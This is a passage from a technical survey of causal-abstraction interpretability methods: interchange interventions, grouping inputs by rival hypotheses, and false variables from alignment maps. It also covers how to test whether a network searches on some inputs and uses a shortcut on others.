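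BERT seems at first to have used the shortcut of ignoring "not". After training on a general collection of inference examples, it was right on 94.4% of the examples without "not" but only 2.2% of those with it. After further training on some of the negated examples, it was right on 90.0% of negated examples with new word pairs. That fits the algorithm, but accuracy cannot show whether BERT stores the relation and then reverses it.

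The swaps can test this, and an interchangeability graph records their results. Each input is a node, and an edge joins two inputs if the swaps between them succeed in both directions. A group of inputs with no failed swaps is a clique, meaning that every node in it has an edge to every other. Within a clique, the high-level model is an exact causal abstraction of the network with respect to the variable, so a claim limited to those inputs needs no threshold.

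Geiger and colleagues report that BERT's behaviour under intervention matched the algorithm on large subsets of the examples, and conclude that BERT implements the algorithm at least partially. Which examples such a subset contains matters as well as how many, because a network that ignored "not" would match the algorithm equally well on a subset with no negated examples.

Later experiments used sentences with several quantifiers, such as "every" and "some". A BERT model matched parts of a larger algorithm, while a simpler network showed none of the algorithm's structure. Researchers tested 14 variables at 11 layers of BERT, and the 154 tests took more than an hour each on average.

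In this approach, one failed swap is enough to keep two inputs out of the same group, which is why Pîslar and colleagues call it too rigid. Out of 1,000 inputs, the invented network from earlier searches on 800, and 98% of the swaps between those 800 succeed. If the failures occur at random, the largest group without a failed swap has fewer than 140 members. A researcher who treated that group as the set of search inputs would conclude that the network searches on less than 14% of its inputs, when it searches on 80%.

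Finding the largest clique is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore settle for a large clique that may not be the largest.

### Dividing the inputs among rival hypotheses

Pîslar and colleagues made two changes. They allow some swaps within a group to fail, and they let several hypotheses compete for the inputs. Each hypothesis has its own graph, in which the edge between inputs i and j has a weight w of 0, 0.5 or 1 according to how many of the two swaps succeed. The IIA of a group S is the average weight over all its pairs:

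$$\mathrm{IIA}(S) = \frac{2}{|S|\,(|S|-1)}\sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} w_{ij}$$

The researcher chooses a threshold λ for this average. The procedure then assigns inputs to hypotheses as follows:

1. For each hypothesis, sort the unassigned inputs by their degree in its graph, starting with the best-connected.
2. Go through the inputs in this order, and add each one to the hypothesis's group if the group's IIA stays at or above λ.
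3. Compare the groups, assign the largest to its hypothesis and remove its inputs from every graph.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no hypothesis can take any more.

The main text of the paper gives a different stopping rule, which is to add inputs until the next one would produce an IIA that "exceeds" λ. That would be the wrong way round for a minimum. The rule in step 2 comes from the appendix, where a worked example with eight inputs and a threshold of 0.4 makes it clear. The procedure tries inputs 1, 7, 4, 5, 3, 2, 8 and 6 in that order and keeps 1, 7, 4, 5 and 2, which together have an IIA of 0.45. It skips input 3 but still tries input 2, so an unsuitable input does not end the search.

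Any inputs left at the end go to a trivial model, whose only variable holds the final answer. This model passes every swap if the alignment covers everything that the output depends on, because the network then gives the source input's answer regardless of how it computed that answer. In the addition experiment described below, the trivial model had perfect IIA at every layer.

Inputs assigned to the trivial model do not count towards strength, because that model does not specify any internal steps. If every input were assigned to it, the IIA would be 1 but the strength would be 0. Assigning every input to a single hypothesis gives a strength of 1 but may give a low IIA. The threshold determines where the result falls between these extremes.

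Measuring strength at several thresholds can also distinguish networks with the same overall IIA. The table compares the invented network with another whose IIA is 0.75 because every swap has a 75% chance of success, whatever the inputs. It gives the strength of the search hypothesis for 1,000 inputs, assuming that swaps succeed or fail independently and that the procedure finds the best group.

| Minimum IIA within the group | Network that searches on 80% of inputs | Network that matches loosely on every input |
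|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | About 0.94 | Below 0.30 |
| 0.90 | About 0.86 | Below 0.06 |
| 0.98 | About 0.80 | Below 0.03 |
| 1.00 | Below 0.14 | Below 0.02 |

For the network that searches on 80% of its inputs, strength stays high until the threshold passes 0.98, the success rate among its search inputs. For the other network, strength falls steeply as soon as the threshold exceeds the overall average. Even for the first network, a single threshold could mislead. At 0.80, the group would include about 144 of the 200 shortcut inputs, because the many successful swaps between search inputs keep the average high.

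### Addition and Boolean logic in GPT-2 small

Pîslar and colleagues tested the procedure on two versions of GPT-2 small, one trained to add three numbers and one trained to evaluate logical formulas. Both networks solved their task perfectly. In the addition task, X, Y and Z each range from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. Six hypotheses each have a single intermediate variable, which holds either one of the numbers (X, Y or Z) or the sum of two of them (X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z).

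For example, suppose the base is 4 + 2 + 8 and the source is 3 + 9 + 7. If we copy the sum of the first two numbers from the source into the base, the high-level model adds 12 to 8 and outputs 20. A network fails this test if the swap leaves its output at 14, the base's answer, or changes it to 19, the source's answer.

The researchers learned a separate alignment for each hypothesis at each of the 12 layers. Up to layer 4, the hypotheses about single numbers had high IIAs, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only the hypothesis about the complete sum fitted. In the layers between, the hypotheses about partial sums had middling IIAs, and X + Y had the highest of the three. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-2 can use X when it processes Y, but cannot yet use Z.

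They applied the grouping procedure at layer 7, with thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. At thresholds of 0.9 and above, combining a hypothesis about a single number with one about a partial sum covered more inputs than either did alone, and the full combination covered the most. This would make sense if, by layer 7, the network had added two of the numbers on some inputs but not others. At 0.8, the combinations had no advantage.

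The formulas in the logic task have the form OP₁(OP₂(X) B OP₃(Y)). Each OP either negates what follows or leaves it unchanged, B is "and" or "or", and X and Y are true or false, which gives 64 possible inputs. A network could evaluate the part in brackets first and then apply OP₁, or it could first use De Morgan's laws to move an outer negation inwards, so that "not (not X and Y)" becomes "X or not Y". Each hypothesis again has one variable, taken from one of these two algorithms.

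At layer 10, no single hypothesis covered more than about half the inputs at an IIA of 1. Combining OP₂(X) with either X or OP₂ covered 75%. Combining OP₂ with OP₁(OP₂(X)), a variable from the De Morgan algorithm, covered 88%. At a threshold of 0.8, every hypothesis covered all 64 inputs, so this threshold could not distinguish the two algorithms.

The coverage figures at an IIA of 1 look less impressive when compared with those an alignment could reach without carrying any information. Suppose the swaps never changed GPT-2's answers. The hypothesis about X would still pass every swap among the 32 inputs in which X is true, because replacing "true" with "true" should change nothing. Among the other 32 inputs, the hypothesis about OP₂(X) would pass every swap between the 16 that share a value of OP₂(X). Together the two hypotheses would cover 75% of the inputs, the same as the real combination.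 The combination that covered 88% does better, since it too would cover at most 75% if the swaps had no effect.

Another weakness of the logic results is that the scores may come largely from pairs that training had already covered. The alignments were learned from 4,096 pairs, which is also the number of ordered pairs that 64 inputs can form.

The addition results are more convincing on both counts. The training set had 256,000 of the million possible pairs, and if the swaps had no effect, each hypothesis could cover only 10% of the inputs at an IIA of 1. However, the procedure does not produce a rule explaining which additions belong to which group.

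### Buckets within one hypothesis

Li and colleagues start with a hypothesis that holds on only some inputs, and use a four-step method to try to find what distinguishes those inputs from the rest.

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment for the hypothesis, by distributed alignment search or another method. The remaining steps are most useful if its IIA is well above chance but well below 1.
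3. Test every pair in a sample of inputs, build the interchangeability graph and divide the inputs into buckets.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket an input belongs to, and apply it to new inputs.

In the third step, an edge again requires both swaps to succeed. The density of a group is the share of its pairs that have an edge. Li and colleagues required a density of at least 0.98 in all their experiments.

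To find a bucket, the algorithm takes the ten inputs with the most edges as starting points. It builds a group from each one by repeatedly adding the input that leaves the density highest, and stops when any further addition would take the density below 0.98. The largest of the ten groups becomes a bucket. The algorithm then removes that bucket's inputs and repeats the search, up to a maximum number of buckets that the researcher sets. The remaining inputs form a final bucket. The algorithm reconsiders all the remaining inputs at every step, whereas the procedure of Pîslar and colleagues fixes the order of the inputs at the start of each round.

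A density of 0.98 is stricter than an IIA of 0.98, because a pair counts towards density only if the swaps succeed in both directions. In the invented network, 98% of the swaps between search inputs succeed. If the failures are independent, both directions succeed for only about 96% of pairs, so the 800 search inputs would not qualify as one bucket. The largest group that did qualify would contain at most a little over half of them, and the rest might end up in other buckets or among the leftovers. A researcher estimating how often a network searches should check whether separate buckets differ meaningfully before treating them as different kinds of input.

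The classifier in the fourth step can use features that a person would recognise, such as an item's position in a list. It can also use features from a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Testing on new inputs matters because the algorithm chooses each bucket for its successful swaps, so the success rate within a bucket overstates how well the hypothesis will do on other inputs.

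#### Recovering a logical formula

The first experiment used the formula "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃". The hypothesis that one location held the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78, and the inputs fell into two buckets depending on whether "o₁ and o₂" was true.

In the bucket where "o₁ and o₂" is false, the final answer equals o₃, so a location that holds only o₃ behaves as if it held the answer. Swaps within this bucket can change the answer, and their success is evidence about what the location holds. In the bucket where "o₁ and o₂" is true, the final answer is always true, so swaps within that bucket should not change it.

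Li and colleagues took the division as a sign that the hypothesis was missing a variable for "o₁ and o₂", which they call o₄. When they repeated the procedure for o₄, one location matched it almost perfectly, but an earlier one matched it only partly. Dividing the inputs based on the swaps at the earlier location gave two buckets, one containing only inputs with o₁ false. This suggested that the earlier location held o₁, and a separate search for alignments also placed o₁ there.

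The two rounds recovered the whole formula, starting from a hypothesis that contained only the final answer. They also supported this formula over "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", which gives the same answers by different steps. Recovering an algorithm this way still depends on a researcher recognising what the inputs in a bucket have in common, which is easier when the formula is known. Li and colleagues describe the method as closer to a structured search through possible programs than to a general solution.

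#### Retrieval by position

Li and colleagues tested retrieval by position in Gemma 2 2B on 512 prompts. Each prompt had ten sentences of the form "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about who filled one of the containers. As described earlier, the graph had a density of only 24%, and the hypothesis held mainly for questions about the first three groups or the last.

| How new inputs were selected | IIA | Density |
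|---|---|---|
| By position in the list | 90% | 81% |
| By sparse autoencoder features | 98% | 97% |

Neither selection reached the 0.98 density required of the original bucket, and the position rule fell well short. Lower density is expected when replacing a group chosen for its successful swaps with a rule that covers new inputs.

The result is still good evidence for retrieval by position on these inputs. If the four positions are equally common, the base and source have different positions in three quarters of pairs. In those pairs the swap should change the answer, so an alignment that carried no information could not score close to 90%.

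Selecting prompts by internal features worked better than the position rule, so position alone does not determine where the hypothesis holds. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the network's representations encode the difference between the buckets. But the features might instead pick out prompts that are easy to swap for some other reason, and the success rates alone don't rule this out.

#### Languages spoken in cities

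The third experiment used RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether researchers can separate facts that a language model stores together. Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama 3.1 8B's activations that holds the language spoken in a city. Swapping this part between San Francisco and Paris should change the model's answer about the language but not its answers about the continent or time zone.

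They learned the alignment with a variant of distributed alignment search whose loss has two parts. One part rewards swaps that carry over the source city's language, and the other rewards swaps that leave the answers to different questions unchanged. Training used five times as many pairs to test the language as to test the other facts, but the alignment's IIA for language on new inputs was only 14.3%.

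The interchangeability graph had a density of about 10%. Its dense parts were a bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and a bucket of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities, where people speak other languages, were loosely connected and had a very low IIA. A classifier based on sparse autoencoder features reproduced this division with 90% accuracy.

Li and colleagues conclude that the alignment separates a few large language groups but does not hold language in general. The buckets make this failure much easier to understand than the 14.3% figure does. Swapping one English-speaking city for another should leave the answer unchanged whether or not the alignment holds language, so the 98% is not evidence that it does, even for these cities. Swaps between different languages are informative, and they usually failed.

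### One model that combines several mechanisms

Dividing the inputs works best when a network uses one mechanism on some of them and another on the rest. In the list task, the position hypothesis fails for questions about the middle groups, and putting those questions in the leftover bucket does not explain what the network does on them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues addressed this with the causal model described earlier, which combines position with two other mechanisms.

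This model covers the whole list, unlike the partial hypothesis it replaced. Under this model, the position hypothesis works near the ends of the list because position outweighs the other two mechanisms there, although they are still present. Dividing the inputs into buckets would represent this gradual change as a boundary whose location depends on the threshold.

Combining mechanisms also poses a problem, because a model with adjustable weights can fit more patterns of behaviour than one without them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' comparison of models with and without each mechanism helps by showing how much each one adds. Their similarity score compares whole probability distributions and is not an IIA, so it cannot be placed on Pîslar and colleagues' scale of strength and IIA.

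### Applying the methods to search and a shortcut

Suppose a researcher wants to find the trees on which a path-finding network climbs from the goal's parent and those on which it steps into the larger branch. With 1,000 trees, each alignment requires 999,000 swaps. The researcher should calculate edge weights only from discriminating swaps, leave the other pairs out of the averages, and require every tree in a group to take part in a reasonable number of discriminating swaps.

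A large clique would support the claim that the network climbs on some trees. But the clique's size would be a poor estimate of the number of such trees, because scattered failures can make the largest clique much smaller than the full set of trees on which the network climbs.

To use the procedure of Pîslar and colleagues, the researcher must also write the shortcut, the larger-branch rule, as a high-level model. This model could have an intermediate variable, with its own alignment, that records which branch under the root is larger. If the network uses the rule, swapping this variable should redirect the network's first step. The procedure would then assign some trees to the climb, some to the larger-branch rule and the rest to the trivial model.

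Pîslar and colleagues define strength as the share of inputs assigned to any model other than the trivial one, so it would include the trees assigned to the shortcut. If the climb covered 80% of the trees and the larger-branch rule another 15%, the strength would be 0.95, but only the 80% would support the claim that the network searches. The researcher should report the two shares separately.

A tree may also fit both hypotheses, particularly if the network runs the climb and the shortcut together. The procedure assigns each tree to only one hypothesis, and a tree that fits both goes to the one with the largest group in that round. Running the procedure again with trees always assigned to the climb first, and then with the shortcut first, would show how much the search share depends on the order of assignment.

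With a depth limit, many swaps would succeed in only one direction, because deep trees can work as sources but often fail as bases. Such a pair has an edge of weight 0.5 in Pîslar and colleagues' graph but no edge in Li and colleagues' graph, which would therefore exclude deep trees more sharply.

Bucketing could help when nobody knows what makes the network stop climbing. The researcher would compare the buckets by path length, difference in branch size and number of leaves, then train a classifier on these features. If the classifier showed that the network climbs when the goal is at most five edges away, the researcher could repeat the swaps on new trees that meet this condition. A classifier based on internal activations might select trees more accurately, but a researcher couldn't check its rule by looking at a tree.

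The leftover bucket needs its own test before it can be labelled as shortcut inputs. The network might use the larger-branch rule on those trees, or it might climb the tree but store the goal's parent somewhere else. An interchange intervention on the larger-branch variable would help distinguish these cases. If both variables influence the answer on the same tree, a weighted model like that of Gur-Arieh and colleagues would describe the network better than assigning the tree to one method.

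## When a high score on a subset does not show search

Suppose a researcher finds a group of trees where 98% of swaps give the answer expected if the network climbs. The network may climb on those trees, but the score could also be high because the copied parent makes no difference to the answer, or because the group is a chance collection of unrelated successes. An alignment map could also produce the score by supplying a variable that the network never uses.

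### Variables that hardly vary

Some base inputs cannot form a discriminating pair because no swap would change the predicted answer. In the path-finding task, a move is forced when the current node has only one child. A swap can copy in any node below the current one as the goal's parent, and the climb will still end at that child. A network that ignores the goal and takes the only available edge passes every such swap. Chess has the same problem when a player in check has only one legal reply, because a network that looks several moves ahead and one that only follows the rules would both play it.

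The variable does not have to be constant to inflate the score. If it has two values that call for different answers, and a share r of the subset has the rarer value, a network that answers correctly but ignores the swaps scores

$$\mathrm{IIA} = 1 - 2r(1-r)$$

The IIA is 0.905 when r is 5%, and 0.98 when r is 1%.

Procedures that look for dense groups tend to find such subsets, like the single-language buckets Li and colleagues found. Among 1,000 trees with 16 possible node labels, the goal's parent must have the same label in at least 63 trees. Even an alignment whose swaps never affect the network can therefore produce a clique of 63 trees.

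Researchers can again fix this by calculating IIA from discriminating pairs and reporting how many the subset contains. If the subset has almost none, they should record its inputs as undetermined and not count them as search inputs.

The network might still climb on a forced move, since it may have no way to turn the climb off. A researcher could test this by copying F into the network as the goal's parent and checking whether the next layer writes F's parent. If it does, that would be evidence that the network climbs, but not that it uses the climb to choose the move, which the search claim also requires.

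### Groups that appear by chance

To see how high a score can result just from picking inputs for their successful swaps, suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair of inputs has an edge. This is what would happen if swaps succeeded independently 71% of the time, because an edge requires success in both directions and 0.71² is about 0.5. Among n inputs, the expected number of groups of k inputs with every edge present is

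$$E_k = \binom{n}{k}\,2^{-k(k-1)/2}$$

With 1,000 inputs, this gives an average of about 17 cliques of 15 inputs but only 0.03 cliques of 16, so the largest clique will usually have 15 members. All 210 swaps within it succeed, so its IIA is 1, although its members have nothing in common.

Groups that arise by chance can be much larger than 15, because their size grows quickly as the overall success rate rises. If a random 90% of pairs have an edge, the largest clique has around 70 members. The largest group with a density of 0.98, the minimum that Li and colleagues used, has almost 120. A researcher can estimate the group size expected by chance by shuffling the edges and running the same algorithm on the shuffled graph. The shuffle should keep each input's number of edges, since some inputs may be easier to swap than others.

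Checking a bucket's score requires new inputs, because the network will normally give the same outputs if the same swaps are repeated. A classifier can select these inputs, as in Li and colleagues' method. For the chance clique, swaps between the selected inputs would succeed only 71% of the time, so the probability that 20 independent swaps all succeed would be about one in a thousand.

Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the class of inputs before running any swaps. For example, they could choose trees with the goal at most four edges from the root. But if they try many classes or classifiers and report the best, they have again selected by outcome, so the final test should use inputs that did not influence the choice.

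Testing on new inputs does not solve the problem of forced moves. A classifier can learn to pick trees whose root has only one child, and swaps among new trees of this kind will also succeed.

### Testing the switch

Swaps within a group of search inputs cannot show why the network searches on them. If some internal value turns the search on, that value is on in both the base and the source, so the swaps never change it. The score would be the same whether branch size or path length triggered the search.

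A researcher can test this by adding the switch to the high-level model as a variable, much as Li and colleagues did with "o₁ and o₂" in their logic task. For the path-finding task, suppose the hypothesis is that the network climbs when the two branches under the root differ by at most two nodes, and otherwise steps into the larger branch. The high-level model needs three variables:

- P, the goal's parent
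- R, the root's child with the larger branch
- M, the switch, which is 1 if the branches differ by at most two nodes and 0 otherwise

At the root, the output rule is

$$Y = \begin{cases}\text{the child of the root reached by climbing from } P & \text{if } M = 1\\ R & \text{if } M = 0\end{cases}$$

The most useful base trees have the goal in the smaller branch, where the two methods give different answers. The table shows what the model predicts for them. A search tree is one with M = 1, and a shortcut tree is one with M = 0.

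| Base | Copied from the source | Predicted first step |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut tree | M from a search tree | Changes from the larger branch to the goal's branch |
| Search tree | M from a shortcut tree | Changes from the goal's branch to the larger branch |
| Shortcut tree | P from any tree | Does not change |
| Search tree | R from any tree | Does not change |
| Shortcut tree | M and P from a search tree | Leads towards the copied parent |

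Copying M into a shortcut tree should correct the network's mistake, and copying it into a search tree should cause one. Because the root has only two children, a swap that merely disrupted the network might sometimes do either, but it would not reliably do both. The researcher must keep the trees that the network answers wrongly, because the usual filter would remove this test's shortcut trees.

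Copying M alone into a shortcut tree works only if the network writes the goal's parent on such trees. If the switch prevents this, a later layer may have no parent from which to start the climb. Copying M and P together could then succeed where copying M alone fails, which would show that the switch controls whether the network writes the parent.

The extended model also predicts the results of swaps between search trees and shortcut trees. If its IIA is close to 1 for those pairs too, the researcher no longer has to restrict the hypothesis to a subset.

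Some networks search on only some inputs without having an internal switch that turns search on or off. For example, a transformer that climbs one edge per layer runs out of layers on deep trees, and no internal value needs to record this. Failing to find M is therefore evidence against the proposed switch, but not against the claim that the network searches on some trees. Finding M is not conclusive either, because a learned alignment map can easily make a two-valued variable seem present when it is not.

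### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

An alignment map is supposed to find a variable in the network, but a flexible enough map can compute the variable itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm with perfect IIA, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
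2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network already gives the algorithm's answer on every input.

The second assumption means that the activations identify the input completely. Roughly, an unrestricted map can then compute from them what the algorithm would store and, after a swap, produce activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting. The theorem does not show that training would find such a map.

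The fifth assumption is easier to meet on a subset. A network that always steps into the larger branch disagrees with the climb on many trees, but agrees with it whenever the goal is in the larger branch. If a researcher keeps only those trees and the other assumptions hold, some alignment map will give the climb an IIA of 1 on that subset.

Sutter and colleagues tested how far this happens in practice, using reversible neural networks as alignment maps. One task, described earlier, was to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. With linear maps, the hypothesis that the network computes both equality relations had a much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones. With the neural-network map, its IIA was near the maximum in every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the network computes the relations disappeared. With this map, the IIA exceeded 80% even in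 an untrained network. But the IIA for the hypothesis that the network stores the first object stayed at about 50% with every map. Additional experiments suggested that the neural-network map was too small to extract the object, so a trainable map does not fit every algorithm.

They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The high-level model uses one variable, the order in which the names appear, to predict who receives the object. The neural-network maps reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer map stayed near 100% throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps.

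One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps followed the model's accuracy more closely and approached 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but cannot justify the restriction formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task. A linear map can also miss a variable that the network stores in a non-linear way. A researcher who needs a more flexible map should at least report how IIA changes with the map's complexity, and the IIA of the same kind of map on an untrained network.

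New inputs can also expose overfitting, but only if they differ enough from the old ones. The neural-network maps worked on held-out sentences of the same kind, but their IIA was low when the training and test sentences used different names. A similar test for path-finding would learn the alignment from some node labels and test it on others. A low score would not necessarily mean overfitting, because even a correct rotation learned from ten labels might miss the directions that represent the other six.

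### Parasite features

Restricting the alignment map to linear functions does not remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can create a false variable, called a parasite feature, by connecting two directions in the activations that the network itself does not connect. Inputs separate according to some property along one of these, the discriminative direction, and changing the activations along the other, the steering direction, alters the output.

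One thought experiment starts with an English language model that matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, and adds a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. But an alignment map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Copying the combined variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then makes the model continue with "are" instead of "is". This looks like evidence that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

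The algebra of a swap shows how this works. With a linear map and one aligned coordinate, the activations after the swap are

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \langle r,\ h_s - h_b\rangle\, w$$

where h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The map measures the difference between source and base along direction r and adds it along direction w. Nothing requires the network itself to connect the two.

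Suppose the first coordinate is gender, and the second controls the verb, which is plural when the second coordinate is above zero. A sentence about a man is at (−1, −1) and one about a woman is at (1, −1), so both get a singular verb. Let r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying from the woman's sentence into the man's gives (−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1), which makes the verb plural. Copying between two sentences about men changes nothing.

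A rotation is more limited because r and w must be the same direction. If both lie along the diagonal, the swap moves the man's sentence only to (0, 0), on the boundary between singular and plural. If the gender coordinates were −2 and 2, the swap would move it to (0, 1) and the verb would become plural. Sutter and colleagues prove that parasite features can exist for both kinds of map, but a rotation requires the two groups to be further apart.

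They then looked for such features in existing language models, using a map that rotates the activations and then applies a linear transformation to two of the new coordinates. In the Pythia model with one billion parameters, swaps using this map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, including on held-out sentences. In GPT-2 medium, a rotation alone worked about as well, raising the odds of the target verb about twelvefold at its best layer.

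The second experiment tested a more plausible variable than gender agreement in English verbs. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store a "carry" variable, which records that the units add up to more than 9 and the tens digit must go up by one. If so, copying this variable from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable, but the more flexible map produced the predicted changes, which would ordinarily count as evidence that the network uses the variable.

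Several checks suggested otherwise. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two aligned coordinates from the activations, accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact network. They also moved the activations point by point across the plane of these coordinates. One diagonal separated the sums with a carry from those without, but moving along the perpendicular diagonal changed the answer. The original activations all lay in a region where the answer did not change. For a genuine variable, subject-verb agreement in number, the activations for sentences with singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produced the matching verb form.

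The most persuasive check replaced 10 with other numbers. The same method could use the carry to raise or lower the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. A carry in ordinary addition has no such effects, so the method's success with 10 is weak evidence for a carry variable.

Llama could still store a carry somewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form. The small effect of removing the coordinates does not settle this, because networks can compensate for missing components. Researchers also disagree about when such a result is false. In a dispute over a similar illusion, some replied that a genuine variable may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Sutter and colleagues' definition requires the two directions to be causally independent in the network, and they acknowledge that causal independence is hard to define exactly.

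Tests on new inputs did not expose these features. In another experiment, a map learned to use a review's topic, food or entertainment, to control whether Llama called the review positive or negative. On reviews whose nouns and adjectives were all new, swaps between topics still raised the probability of the target label relative to the other label by a factor of 37. The false variable generalises because the direction that separates the topics also exists for new words.

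Two directions can imitate a binary variable more easily than they can imitate a climb. The climb looks up the copied parent in the base tree, so the same source should push the answer towards B in one base and towards C in another. A parasite feature that only pushes the answer towards B cannot do this. Discriminating pairs that reuse one source with several bases are therefore a useful check.

The proposed switch M is more vulnerable because the activations probably separate trees by the difference in branch size, and some other direction may shift the answer from one branch to the other. A researcher should therefore also learn control alignments for hypotheses that are certainly false, such as a switch that uses the same difference in branch size to reverse the network's choice of branch. If the controls score as high as M, the score for M is not evidence of a switch.

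### More than one algorithm with a perfect score

Two hypotheses can both succeed even without a learned map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for this checks whether at least one input is true and whether they are not both true, then combines the results. Another checks separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A". Méloux and colleagues tested every group of units as a possible location for the variables, without learning a rotation. Both algorithms had alignments with an IIA of 1, and there were 159 perfect alignments in all.

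Two true-or-false inputs give only four cases, so few swaps can distinguish the algorithms. Larger tasks allow more demanding tests, but restricting a claim to a small or uniform subset removes some of them. A researcher who finds perfect IIA for the climb within a bucket should therefore test the larger-branch rule on the same trees. If both hypotheses score close to 1, the claim that the network searches on those trees remains unverified.

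### Calibrating the method on planted algorithms

We can also answer these objections by testing the whole method on networks whose algorithms are already known. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers with planted algorithms. It builds on interchange intervention training, which adjusts a network's weights until swaps have the predicted effects, as in the earlier AND example.

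This training never swaps the parts of the network that have no counterpart in the high-level model, so those parts can still affect the output even if every aligned part behaves perfectly. Gupta and colleagues therefore swap the unaligned parts as well, and penalise the network if its answer changes. They trained the 16 main networks until the IIA was 100% and no swap of an unaligned part changed the answer on the validation data. Without the penalty, some unaligned parts had far larger effects than they should have.

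The same check is useful for ordinary networks. On the trees in a search bucket, a researcher can swap parts of the network that the search hypothesis leaves out. If the network's answers change, a shortcut may be contributing to them on those trees, even if every swap of the goal's parent succeeds.

In a calibration test for partial search, a researcher would plant the model with P, R and M in a path-finding transformer by training the transformer on that model's outputs, including its wrong answers on shortcut trees. The researcher could choose the distribution of trees so that the network searches on 80% of them, and plant other algorithms in similar networks for comparison.

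| Planted algorithm | What a sound method should report |
|---|---|
| Switches between the climb and the larger-branch rule | Search on about 80% of trees, with the boundary at a difference of two nodes |
| Climbs on every tree | Search on nearly every tree where swaps can test it |
| Always steps into the larger branch | No search group larger than chance would produce |
| Adds weighted contributions from both | Agreement that changes gradually with branch size |

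Someone who does not know which network is which would then apply the whole method to each. Comparing the results with the planted algorithms would show how many search trees the method misses and how many shortcut trees it wrongly includes. Repeating the test with search on 5%, 20% and 50% of trees would show how rare search can be before the method fails to detect it.

Networks that only use the larger-branch rule are especially useful for setting a threshold, because any search group the method finds in them is a false positive. Even if the method finds no search group in 20 such networks, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 networks without a false positive.

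A method that succeeds on planted networks could still fail on others. Gupta and colleagues show that their networks have more realistic weights than transformers compiled from a program, but their training still assigns each variable to chosen components. A network that learns path-finding from examples alone may spread the switch over many components or have no clear switch. Failure on planted networks would be more informative, since a method that cannot recover a planted mixture is unlikely to recover a messier one.

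## Planning that appears on some inputs in game-playing and language models

Ordinary chess networks and language models are not built to run a known algorithm, so researchers have to infer from experiments how they choose their outputs. Most have looked for planning, meaning that a network represents a future step and uses that representation before the step comes. Search in the strict sense also requires comparing alternatives. A chess network can plan without searching if it recognises a familiar position and retrieves the moves that usually follow.

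The main studies of planning measure effects such as how far a move's probability falls or how often a rhyme changes, and none reports an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Several find that the effect depends heavily on the input.

### A box-pushing network that revises its plan

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues published a study of a network with 1.29 million parameters that plays Sokoban levels with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next move, so it can keep working on a level while it plays.

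Probes could read planned box movements from this state. For each square, a probe predicted which direction a box would next move from it, with an F1 score of 86.4% on hard levels. It identified at least 90% of these movements 50 steps before they happened.

To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers edited the activations at a square. They changed them just enough to raise the probe's score for a different direction to a set value and to set its scores for the other directions to zero. The box then moved as intended in 49.3% of about 24,000 tests. A probe for the player's movements had an F1 score of 72.3%, but edits based on it worked in only 7.1% of tests. The plan that controls the network's behaviour therefore seems to consist mainly of box movements.

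The network tended to ignore edits that would have trapped a box, which may explain some of the failures. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also report a best-case figure of 82.5%, which counts a situation as a success if any of three alternative directions worked without trapping the box. But three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance of success, would produce at least one success 87% of the time, so the higher figure does not show that trapped boxes explain the failures. Separate success rates for edits that would and would not trap a box would be more informative.

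The network also plans better when it has more time. In a "thinking step", the researchers show it the same position again and ignore the move it chooses. Six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7%, with larger gains on levels that have longer solutions. On levels that the network solved only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. The plan that the probe read became longer and more accurate during the thinking steps.

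Without thinking steps, the network sometimes gains time by walking in a circle without touching a box. The probe's F1 score averaged 51% at the start of these circles, compared with 68% at the same time step in other games. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. An average over all moves would therefore mix moves made when the network has a plan with moves made while it is still forming one.

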